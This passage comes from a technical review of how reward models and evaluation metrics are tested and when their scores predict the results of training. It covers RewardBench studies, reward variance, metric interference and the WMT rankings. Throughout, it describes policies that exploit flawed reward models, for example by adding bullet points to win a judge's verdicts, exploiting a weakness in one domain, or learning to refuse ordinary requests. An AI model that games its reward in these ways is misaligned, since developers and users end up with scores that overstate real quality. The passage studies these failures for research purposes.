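Some developers plan training to limit how long a model is optimized against an exploitable reward. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Amazon in eight stages, mostly putting those with checkable rewards first. They trained on a judge's preferences for open-ended answers last, so that the model had the least time to exploit the most vulnerable reward. They used a rubric judge for instruction following in an earlier stage and saw no serious reward hacking, probably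 because the model already did most of what the judge rewarded. They note that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons.

Other methods change the reward before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training. It also describes rubric dropout, which removes a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. By Gao and colleagues' formula, collecting new labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times during a run would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as reliable as the first.

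Even perfect early stopping only preserves the best result that training against the evaluator can produce. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, while the one trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving. Stopping at step 200 would have prevented the first model's decline, but using the stronger judge helped more.

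## Which tests of a reward model predict the results of training on it

A team choosing between ten reward models usually doesn't have the compute to train a policy on each, so it scores them on a test that needs less compute and trains on the one that scores highest. This works only if the test has predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict the quality of policies later trained on the reward models. To measure this, researchers can score several reward models on the test, train the same starting policy on each, and calculate the correlation between the test scores and the quality of the trained policies.

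The best-known test, *RewardBench* (2024), did not check whether its scores predict the results of training on a reward model. Several teams have since trained policies to find out whether a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers predicts those results.

### Why the correlations are uncertain

Each data point requires training a policy and evaluating it, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) covered only nine reward models, and comparing the trained policies took 12,190 human votes. The table uses the standard approximation for normally distributed data to show how little a correlation of 0.8 establishes with so few points.

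| Reward models | 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.52 to 0.93 |
| 113 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

These intervals are valid only if the researchers chose the test in advance, but most studies compare many tests and highlight the best. With nine reward models and 12 independent tests that predict nothing, at least one test will correlate with the outcome above 0.67 about a quarter of the time.

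*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its ranking of reward models matches the results of training better than two other benchmarks. Its Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Those values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The benchmark scored 0.93 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, but another benchmark scored 0.66 on NDCG with a Spearman correlation of only 0.03.

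### Equal accuracy, different policies

Wen and colleagues got more out of a few training runs by using a synthetic design. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on preference data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels, and optimized a policy against each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the imperfect model delivered:

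$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{tested}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are trained on the tested and gold reward models. If training on the gold model raises the gold score from 2 to 6 and training on the tested model raises it from 2 to 5, the result is 0.75.

RewardBench accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent runs. Reward models with similar accuracy also produced policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate model each time and averaged the reciprocal of its policy's rank. The result for PPO was 0.52, close to the 0.5 that a policy would score if it always ranked second.

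Accuracy would be enough if errors were independent of quality and both were normally distributed. In that case, a reward model with accuracy $a$ on random pairs of answers would turn a fixed share of every increase in score into real improvement:

$$\text{share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The share is 21% at 65% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 79% at 85%. Wen and colleagues calculated this relation numerically and compared it with their best-of-n results, which included clear outliers. As optimization continued, the gold score hardly fell when one reward model was the gold standard, but fell for nearly every tested model when another was, even at similar accuracy. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but the outcome also depends on whether a policy can find and repeatedly exploit the reward model's mistakes.

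This design probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be for a team choosing between public reward models. The ten reward models had the same architecture and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, while public models also differ in training data and kinds of error.

In the same experiments, accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when each test pair combined an answer ranked high by gold score with a middling one. For best-of-n sampling, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so its later samples are mostly good answers that the reward model has to tell apart. Rewriting the test prompts to differ from the training prompts weakened the correlation for PPO. Even a test on the right subject could predict poorly. Accuracy on maths questions had a correlation of 0.61 with the maths results for best-of-n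 sampling but only 0.15 for PPO.

### Human votes on nine policies

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies instead of relying on a synthetic gold standard. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then used each of the nine reward models to build a separate training set, in which the chosen answer was the one that reward model scored highest and the rejected answer was picked at random from its ranking. They trained a copy of Llama on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate scoring step during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then voted on the trained models' answers.

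Five of the nine policies scored above the original Llama, and the other four scored slightly below it. The scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the best policy's answer to the worst one's about 56% of the time, so the tests had to predict small differences. The size of the reward model was a poor predictor. The policy trained on a 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter model in the same family.

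The team compared 12 measures in 12 domains. The best predictor was simple accuracy on 16,038 pairs of answers that people had voted on. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 whole systems had almost no correlation with the results of training on it. This fits the earlier argument that ranking systems and comparing single outputs are different abilities.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training. This doesn't show that a high score is harmful, because Frick and colleagues chose their reward models partly because they did well on RewardBench. Among models that all do well on a test, the remaining differences in score may have little to do with quality.

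Reward models' accuracy in their weaker categories predicted the outcome better than their average accuracy. When the researchers put accuracy in six categories, such as coding, maths and hard prompts, on a common scale and summarized each model by its weaker categories instead of its average, the correlation rose to as much as 0.80. If one reward model is average in all six categories and another is well above average in five but far below in coding, their averages could be equal, but training on the second could teach the policy to write bad code. Frick and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. With only nine data points, the advantage over the average is uncertain, but the explanation agrees with what happened when translation models exploited one weakness in BLEURT.

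The part of the benchmark based on checkable answers is one of the few tests that compare answers from a single policy. For each prompt in maths, science, coding, general knowledge or instruction following, it takes 32 answers from one model and measures how often the reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% across the nine reward models. The published scores give a correlation of 0.60 between this accuracy and the human ratings of the trained policies, and 0.33 without the top-scoring reward model, Athene-RM-70B.

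These answers could still be a better test for reinforcement learning than the correlation suggests. In DPO, the reward model scored a fixed set of answers from the original Llama, much as in best-of-16 sampling. It never scored the output of a policy that had adapted to it. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may need different qualities for PPO.

### Close answers and many comparisons

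A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, which removes the uncertainty about human preferences. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 public reward models on 500 maths problems and compared 16 ways of building a test for reward models.

They first measured how badly each reward model failed under optimization. For each problem, a policy wrote 1,024 solutions, and the researchers traced how the reward model's score and the true accuracy changed as it chose from larger and larger pools. If $f$ is the curve for true quality and $g$ the curve for the reward model's score, both plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, the degree of overoptimization is

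$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A value of 0 means the two curves coincide. Across the 14 reward models, $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in the results of PPO training. It also predicted best-of-64 results on the same problems, which is much less surprising because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n sampling on them. Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test that would predict it. The table gives the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that some of their test designs explained for one policy.

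| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 3% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 21% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from different models | 92% |
| Three from different models | Three from different models | 94% |

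RewardBench uses the design in the top row for maths. The human solutions average 219 tokens and often skip steps, while the machine solutions average 407 and spell everything out, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking any maths. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, this shortcut mostly disappeared and the test became much more informative.

Comparing several solutions per problem helped further, but only if they came from different models, because changing the style of one solution adds comparisons without adding new mistakes. Wen and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to at most 0.69, and there was no clear gain when the annotation budget was fixed. A program can label extra maths answers cheaply, but an expert has to label each extra piece of medical advice.

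Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test solely to match $\gamma$. The design that best predicted PPO results explained over 83% of their variation, while a design that matched $\gamma$ almost perfectly explained only 74%. They relate this to Goodhart's law, since $\gamma$ depends on the optimization method and is only a stand-in for the result of training. The warning is sensible, but with 14 reward models the difference between 83% and 74% could easily be chance.

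Other work on checkable tasks also finds strong relationships. *PRIME* (2026) tests verifiers, models that check solutions to maths and engineering problems, and then uses some of them to train policies. Accuracy on its benchmark explained 94% of the variation in final results for policies with 8 billion parameters and 92% for those with 14 billion. *PRIME* chose verifiers with a wide range of ability, which tends to raise a correlation. The task probably matters too, because a policy has fewer ways to mislead a verifier about whether a solution is correct than to mislead a judge about whether an essay is good.

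### Why selection is easier to predict than training

The largest of these studies, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), used 113 reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 items covering factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most items, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in other benchmarks. This makes it less likely that a reward model scores well only because its developers trained on the test.

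For best-of-n sampling, the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven other benchmarks, and each reward model chose one. The average quality of a reward model's chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. With 113 reward models, the confidence interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, which makes this by far the most reliable result of its kind.

Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy with PPO on 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks before training was 54.1.

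| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy and its training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Matched to the policy but not to its prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

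The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing from 16 answers, but PPO training on it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A matched reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 improved the same policy by 6.1 points.

Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and the PPO results. Excluding the three deliberately bad reward models changes this correlation to −0.72, although the benchmark's correlation with the best-of-16 sampling results is still 0.66 for the remaining 14. A high overall correlation can therefore reflect nothing more than that a test separates terrible reward models, which no team would have used, from the rest.

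The results of best-of-n sampling are easier to predict than those of PPO because best-of-n closely resembles the test. In both, the reward model compares a few existing answers, and only their order matters. During PPO, the answers change in response to the scores, and the size of each score difference also matters.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The match has to be fairly close, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy count as mismatched even though they share a base model and differ only in their later training. They repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but did not show that this causes the poor results. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's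 own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

The nine matched reward models may also look more alike than they are. For each one, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training runs, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would get the same score as one that reached the same peak and stayed there. All nine could produce a useful policy, but the results don't show how carefully a team would have to monitor the training.

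*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives further evidence that a general benchmark can be misleading. In its experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement in the trained models and was a much worse predictor of it than accuracy on prompts similar to the training prompts. A team can easily test on the policy's own prompts instead, since it has them before training starts.

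### Slow training on an accurate reward model

A reward model can rank a policy's samples correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

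Suppose a policy gives one of three equally likely replies to the woman's question about insulin.

| Reply | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores her fears | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Good | 8 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Excellent | 10 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | | 3 of 3 pairs | 2 of 3 pairs |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.13 |

In a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per reply, the average quality at first rises in proportion to

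$$\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar r$ are the average quality and score. This is 0.1 for model A and 4.4 for model B, so quality initially rises 44 times as fast with the less accurate model. If training continues long enough without a KL penalty, model B's policy will settle on the good reply, with a quality of 8, and model A's policy will reach 10. Which reward model is better depends on how long the team trains.

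Multiplying all of model A's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help if a reward model uses most of its range on text the policy almost never writes, such as gibberish. Some versions of GRPO divide each reward by the spread of scores for that prompt. This gives small differences more effect on training, but it also amplifies random errors.

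Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time is ten times as long. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow and that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The proofs that compare reward models use simplified policies and exact gradients, so the team also trained real language models.

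Their main experiment used Pythia 2.8B as the policy and another reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the ground truth's scores without changing the order in which it ranked answers, so the sixth was perfectly accurate but had a low reward variance. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than the policies trained on less accurate reward models.

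After one pass through the data, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, so the confidence interval for the 0.83 is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98. Including an artificially compressed model also lowers the correlation for accuracy, which the researchers note isn't always negative. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail to predict the results of training, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

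Accuracy mattered more as training went on. In the first few passes, training on some imperfect reward models gave better results than training on the ground truth, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner with these models and could decline. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own scores the most, but not the true reward. A team should therefore use reward variance to reject reward models that barely distinguish the policy's samples, not to pick the best one.

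### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

When an LLM judge explains its verdicts, its reasons can be tested too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical and uses none. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points gets full credit on an ordinary benchmark. If that really is the judge's reason, a policy can get favorable verdicts by adding bullet points.

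The researchers compared two judges with almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct for the wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct for the wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

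The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts whose explanation missed the decisive difference between the answers. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. Both runs rewarded the policy when the judge preferred its answer to another model's, and penalized excessive length. Both policies' rewards rose steadily. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

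To check the reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and decide whether the judge's explanation matched it. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the judge's verdict is right and its explanation matches the reference. The score's correlation with the quality of the trained policies was 0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

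Much of this contrast seems to come from a single policy. Lai and colleagues publish detailed results for six judges, not including RRM-32B. Across those six, the correlation with policy quality is 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still did better, and predicting a collapse is arguably the most important thing a test can do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. In one small counterexample, training Qwen3-14B to give more accurate verdicts lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, averaging 59.4 instead of 59.1.

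A judge's written explanation may not be the cause of its verdict, and an answer can be better for several valid reasons. On 53 examples, Gemini's decisions agreed with those of human annotators with an F1 score of 0.90. This supports Gemini's interpretation of the explanations, but people didn't write most of the reference explanations. For a team whose judge already gives written reasoning, checking the explanations requires little more than an accuracy test and could expose a reliance on formatting before a policy is trained to exploit it.

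### Short trial runs

A trial run trains the actual policy on a candidate reward model for a limited number of steps, then measures the policy's quality. It includes what a static test leaves out, such as the prompts, the algorithm and the match between reward model and policy. A trial could well have identified the reward models that did well on RewardBench 2 but barely improved the Tulu policy. It would also reveal low reward variance, because the policy would hardly change.

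The reward model that gives better results early in training can give worse results later. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares an off-the-shelf judge that reasons before its verdict with a version trained to judge better, both with 4 billion parameters. The policy optimized against the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 from a gold judge but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy optimized against the off-the-shelf judge was rated 542. A trial that ended near the peak would have favoured the trained judge, which would suit a team able to stop there but not one that planned to train for 460 steps and keep the final model. For judges that answered without reasoning, the trained version stayed ahead throughout.

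In the earlier experiments with rubrics and judges, nearly all the important changes came after step 100, and some only after step 700, so a 100-step trial would have missed them.

A trial also has to use the planned training settings. *SimHack* (2026) uses earlier runs with other settings to try to predict when a policy will start exploiting its reward. It finds that the starting policy alone isn't enough to predict the timing, because a policy that rarely exploits the reward at first may discover the exploit during training and amplify it quickly. Changing the order of the training data, the number of samples or the learning rate can also greatly change when this happens. A trial that saves compute by using fewer samples per prompt may therefore predict the full run poorly.

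A short trial is better than any static test at showing whether a policy will learn from a reward model at all, but a test that includes rare errors, or a search through 1,000 samples per prompt, can reveal faults that the policy would not reach in a short run. None of these studies compares short trials with static tests on the same set of reward models, so their relative accuracy is unknown. The table summarizes the evidence on what each test can support.

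| Test | Ranking finished systems | Choosing among samples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of systems | Direct evidence | Weak evidence | Almost no correlation in nine DPO runs |
| Average accuracy on a broad benchmark | Can miss bias towards a system | Strong evidence from 113 reward models | Rejects very bad reward models |
| Accuracy in the weakest categories | Not tested | Not tested | Promising in nine DPO runs |
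| Several close answers per prompt | Not tested | Strong evidence in maths | Good evidence in maths |
| Best-of-n sampling with a trusted check | Little relevance | Direct evidence | Good evidence in maths |
| Reward variance on the policy's samples | Not relevant | Not relevant | Predicts early speed, not final quality |
| Checking a judge's reasons | Not tested | Not tested | Promising in a few PPO runs |
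| Short trial run | Not relevant | Little relevance | Direct evidence about early training only |

For reinforcement learning, it is reasonable to first reject some reward models using a broad benchmark and a check of reward variance, then test the rest on closely matched answers to the planned training prompts to find categories where they are weak, and do trial training runs only with the few that remain. These runs need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model under test. Most of these studies used a benchmark or another model, and only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies.

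## Checking the optimized model with a second evaluator

An evaluator's score nearly always rises when a policy trains on it, as it did for the models that learned to output hotel reviews or refuse ordinary requests, so a high training score is poor evidence that the outputs improved. Many teams check the optimized model with a different evaluator, which helps only to the extent that the two evaluators make different errors.

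Suppose the two evaluators share an error $c$, and each also has a private error, $p_1$ or $p_2$:

$$s_1 = q + c + p_1, \qquad s_2 = q + c + p_2$$

Suppose these parts are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 2 for quality and 1 for each error. If a team selects outputs by the first score and that score rises by 4 points, 2 of them come from quality, 1 from the shared error and 1 from the private error. The second score rises by 3 points because it excludes the first evaluator's private error. This still overstates the improvement in quality by half, and scoring more outputs doesn't change that. If both evaluators reward something that lowers quality, such as padding, both scores can rise while quality falls.

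### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, define metric interference as the use of the same or related metrics both to tune a model and to evaluate it. In an ordinary evaluation, a metric $M$ scores a model's output $h(x)$ for a source $x$, with a reference $r$. Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric $M'$, which may be $M$ or a relative of it:

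$$\hat q = M\big(x,\; h(x; M'),\; r\big)$$

Interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect if it affects the model's weights, for example by filtering the training data or serving as a reward.

Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on single translations. This doesn't show by itself that the two metrics share errors, because two perfect metrics would also agree. The important quantity is the correlation that remains after accounting for quality. If the metrics correlate with each other at $r_{12}$ and with quality at $r_{1q}$ and $r_{2q}$, it is

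$$r_{12\cdot q} = \frac{r_{12}-r_{1q}r_{2q}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1q}^2)(1-r_{2q}^2)}}$$

If two metrics correlated with each other at 0.75 and each correlated with quality at 0.85, their correlation after controlling for quality would be only 0.10. If each correlated with quality at 0.5 instead, it would be 0.67, and most of their agreement would come from shared errors. A team can estimate this remaining correlation from human ratings, but noise in the ratings makes the estimate too high because some real quality is counted as shared error.

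Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2 7B, a language model specialized for translation, to test how interference affects scores. They compared MBR decoding over 20 candidates with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. The table shows their English-to-Chinese results.

| Translations | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
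| Chosen with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| Chosen with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Translations scored highest on COMET, BLEURT or chrF when that same metric was used to choose them. Choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point but lowered the BLEURT score, and choosing with BLEURT did the reverse. MetricX scores improved in both cases. A team could therefore support very different conclusions by choosing which metric to report.

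The fall in chrF, from 43.23 to 39.75, doesn't prove that choosing with COMET made the translations worse. In an earlier study, professionals preferred translations chosen with BLEURT even though these scored nine BLEU points lower. Nobody rated the translations in this experiment, so the table can't show which set is best. In the other three language pairs that Pombal and colleagues tested, choosing with COMET or BLEURT raised the scores from all the neural metrics, which could reflect a real improvement, a shared error or both.

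LLM judges produced the same pattern for Chinese-to-English translation. Prometheus 2 is an open model trained to grade text, and InstructScore is a language model that lists a translation's errors and derives a score from them.

| Translations | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore (closer to 0 is better) | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Chosen with Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
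| Chosen with InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Choosing with either judge slightly raised the other judge's score but lowered the COMET score. Whether a team reported a small improvement or a decline would therefore have depended on which second evaluator it used.

Filtering training data had milder effects. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, choosing the pairs at random or with one of three QE metrics. Nearly all the metrics scored the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data. Even chrF rose, from 24.36 to 26.57, with CometKiwi filtering, so it's quite likely that filtering helped. But each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on data selected with that same metric, so the scores don't show which filter was best.

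The researchers conclude that direct interference distorts scores more than indirect interference. That holds for the two methods they compared, but their indirect method, filtering data once, influences a model's weights only mildly. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which is also indirect.

### Where the scores separate

Scores for individual translations show how the distortion arises. Pombal and colleagues first compared the 70-billion-parameter Tower model with the 7-billion-parameter one, without using a metric to choose either model's output. COMET and chrF agreed in more than 70% of cases on which translation was better. When they compared the smaller model with and without using COMET to choose its output, the two metrics still agreed in about 63% of cases. In most of the others, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score but lowered the chrF score.

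The usual conversion from COMET scores to human preferences also became unreliable. When selection left chrF unchanged, the COMET score rose by almost 2 points on average. Between unrelated systems, a lead of that size normally means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn against that interpretation here because much of the lead may come from the selection itself. They found a similar shift when they compared COMET scores with human ratings from WMT24, so the problem isn't just a disagreement between two automatic metrics.

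The disagreement comes from a minority of translations, so a team can find and read them. The most informative are those whose score rose a lot on the optimized metric but fell on an unrelated one. Some will be good paraphrases that the unrelated metric underrates, and others will contain the errors that the policy is learning to exploit.

### Six metrics that were wrong together

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 candidate translations per source from Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose among them with many metrics, and had people rate the selected translations. The next table compares greedy decoding with the candidates that had the best MetricX-QE score, averaged over 14 language pairs.

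| Evaluator | Greedy decoding | Chosen with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

Besides MetricX-QE itself, six neural metrics scored the chosen translations above greedy decoding: the three in the table, two other versions of CometKiwi and one other version of XCOMET. Among the metrics trained on human ratings, only COMET-22 and BLEURT scored them lower. But in professional-style MQM ratings of six of the language pairs, human raters found the chosen translations worse than greedy decoding overall, and significantly worse from English to Malayalam. A majority vote of the other trained metrics would therefore have favored translations that human raters found worse overall.

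One Chinese source text shows how this can happen. A customer has asked whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet and can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding produced an awkward but accurate sentence, which got an MQM error score of 1. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a more natural sentence in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, which got a score of 11. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both scored this sentence above the greedy translation, so checking one with the other would not have caught the mistake. COMET-22 and CometKiwi23-XXL scored it lower than the greedy translation.

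More generally, choosing with a single metric tended to make translations into widely used languages more fluent, but it made translations less accurate for most language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger benefits because their translation models were less fluent. If so, the same metric can help one generation of models and harm the next, because a better model gains less from the metric's strengths but can lose as much from its errors.

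The human evaluation used 400 source texts per language pair but only one rater for each translation. The same rater scored all translations of a given source, so differences in strictness between raters can't explain the results. A single rater's taste could still affect individual comparisons.

### Metric-tuned systems at WMT

Interference has twice affected WMT's automatic rankings. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B ranked first by automatic scores in all 11 language pairs. Its developers had chosen its outputs by MBR decoding with COMET. In the human evaluation, it was among the winners in eight pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine.

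The organizers attribute the discrepancy to their use of COMET in the ranking, but the ranking combined MetricX with CometKiwi, a relative of COMET. They had picked two metrics with different architectures to reduce this kind of bias. The automatic ranking exaggerated Tower's lead but wasn't far wrong, because Tower was still the best system that any participant entered. Interference more typically exaggerates the lead of a strong system than gives a useless model a perfect score.

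For the 2025 contest, the organizers averaged scores from three trained metrics and two LLM judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, had the best average in every language pair but one. Kocmi and colleagues report that human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. It was still the best of the smaller open systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

The WMT25 organizers added the LLM judges partly to counter the advantage of systems tuned on trained metrics. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* acknowledges that some teams had already used the same judging method as a reward. The paper's separate scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show differences that the average hid.

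| Evaluator | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead, while both LLM judges put Gemini ahead. Because the trained metrics made up three fifths of the average, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first and Gemini eighth. Tuning could explain the split, but so could a difference in what the evaluators were told. Many systems answered in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the judges' prompt named the target language, while CometKiwi had no such information. An average hides this split between the two kinds of evaluator, but whatever its cause, such a clear split is a good reason to get human ratings.

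### The WMT25 natural experiment

To see how much metric-tuned systems had affected their results, Lavie and colleagues recalculated each evaluator's agreement with human rankings using only systems very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mainly general language models and public translation services.

| Evaluator | All systems (SPA) | Without likely metric-tuned systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
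| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Command R 7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

With the smaller set of systems, COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. COMET-22's gap behind chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning on COMET could explain most of chrF's surprising lead.

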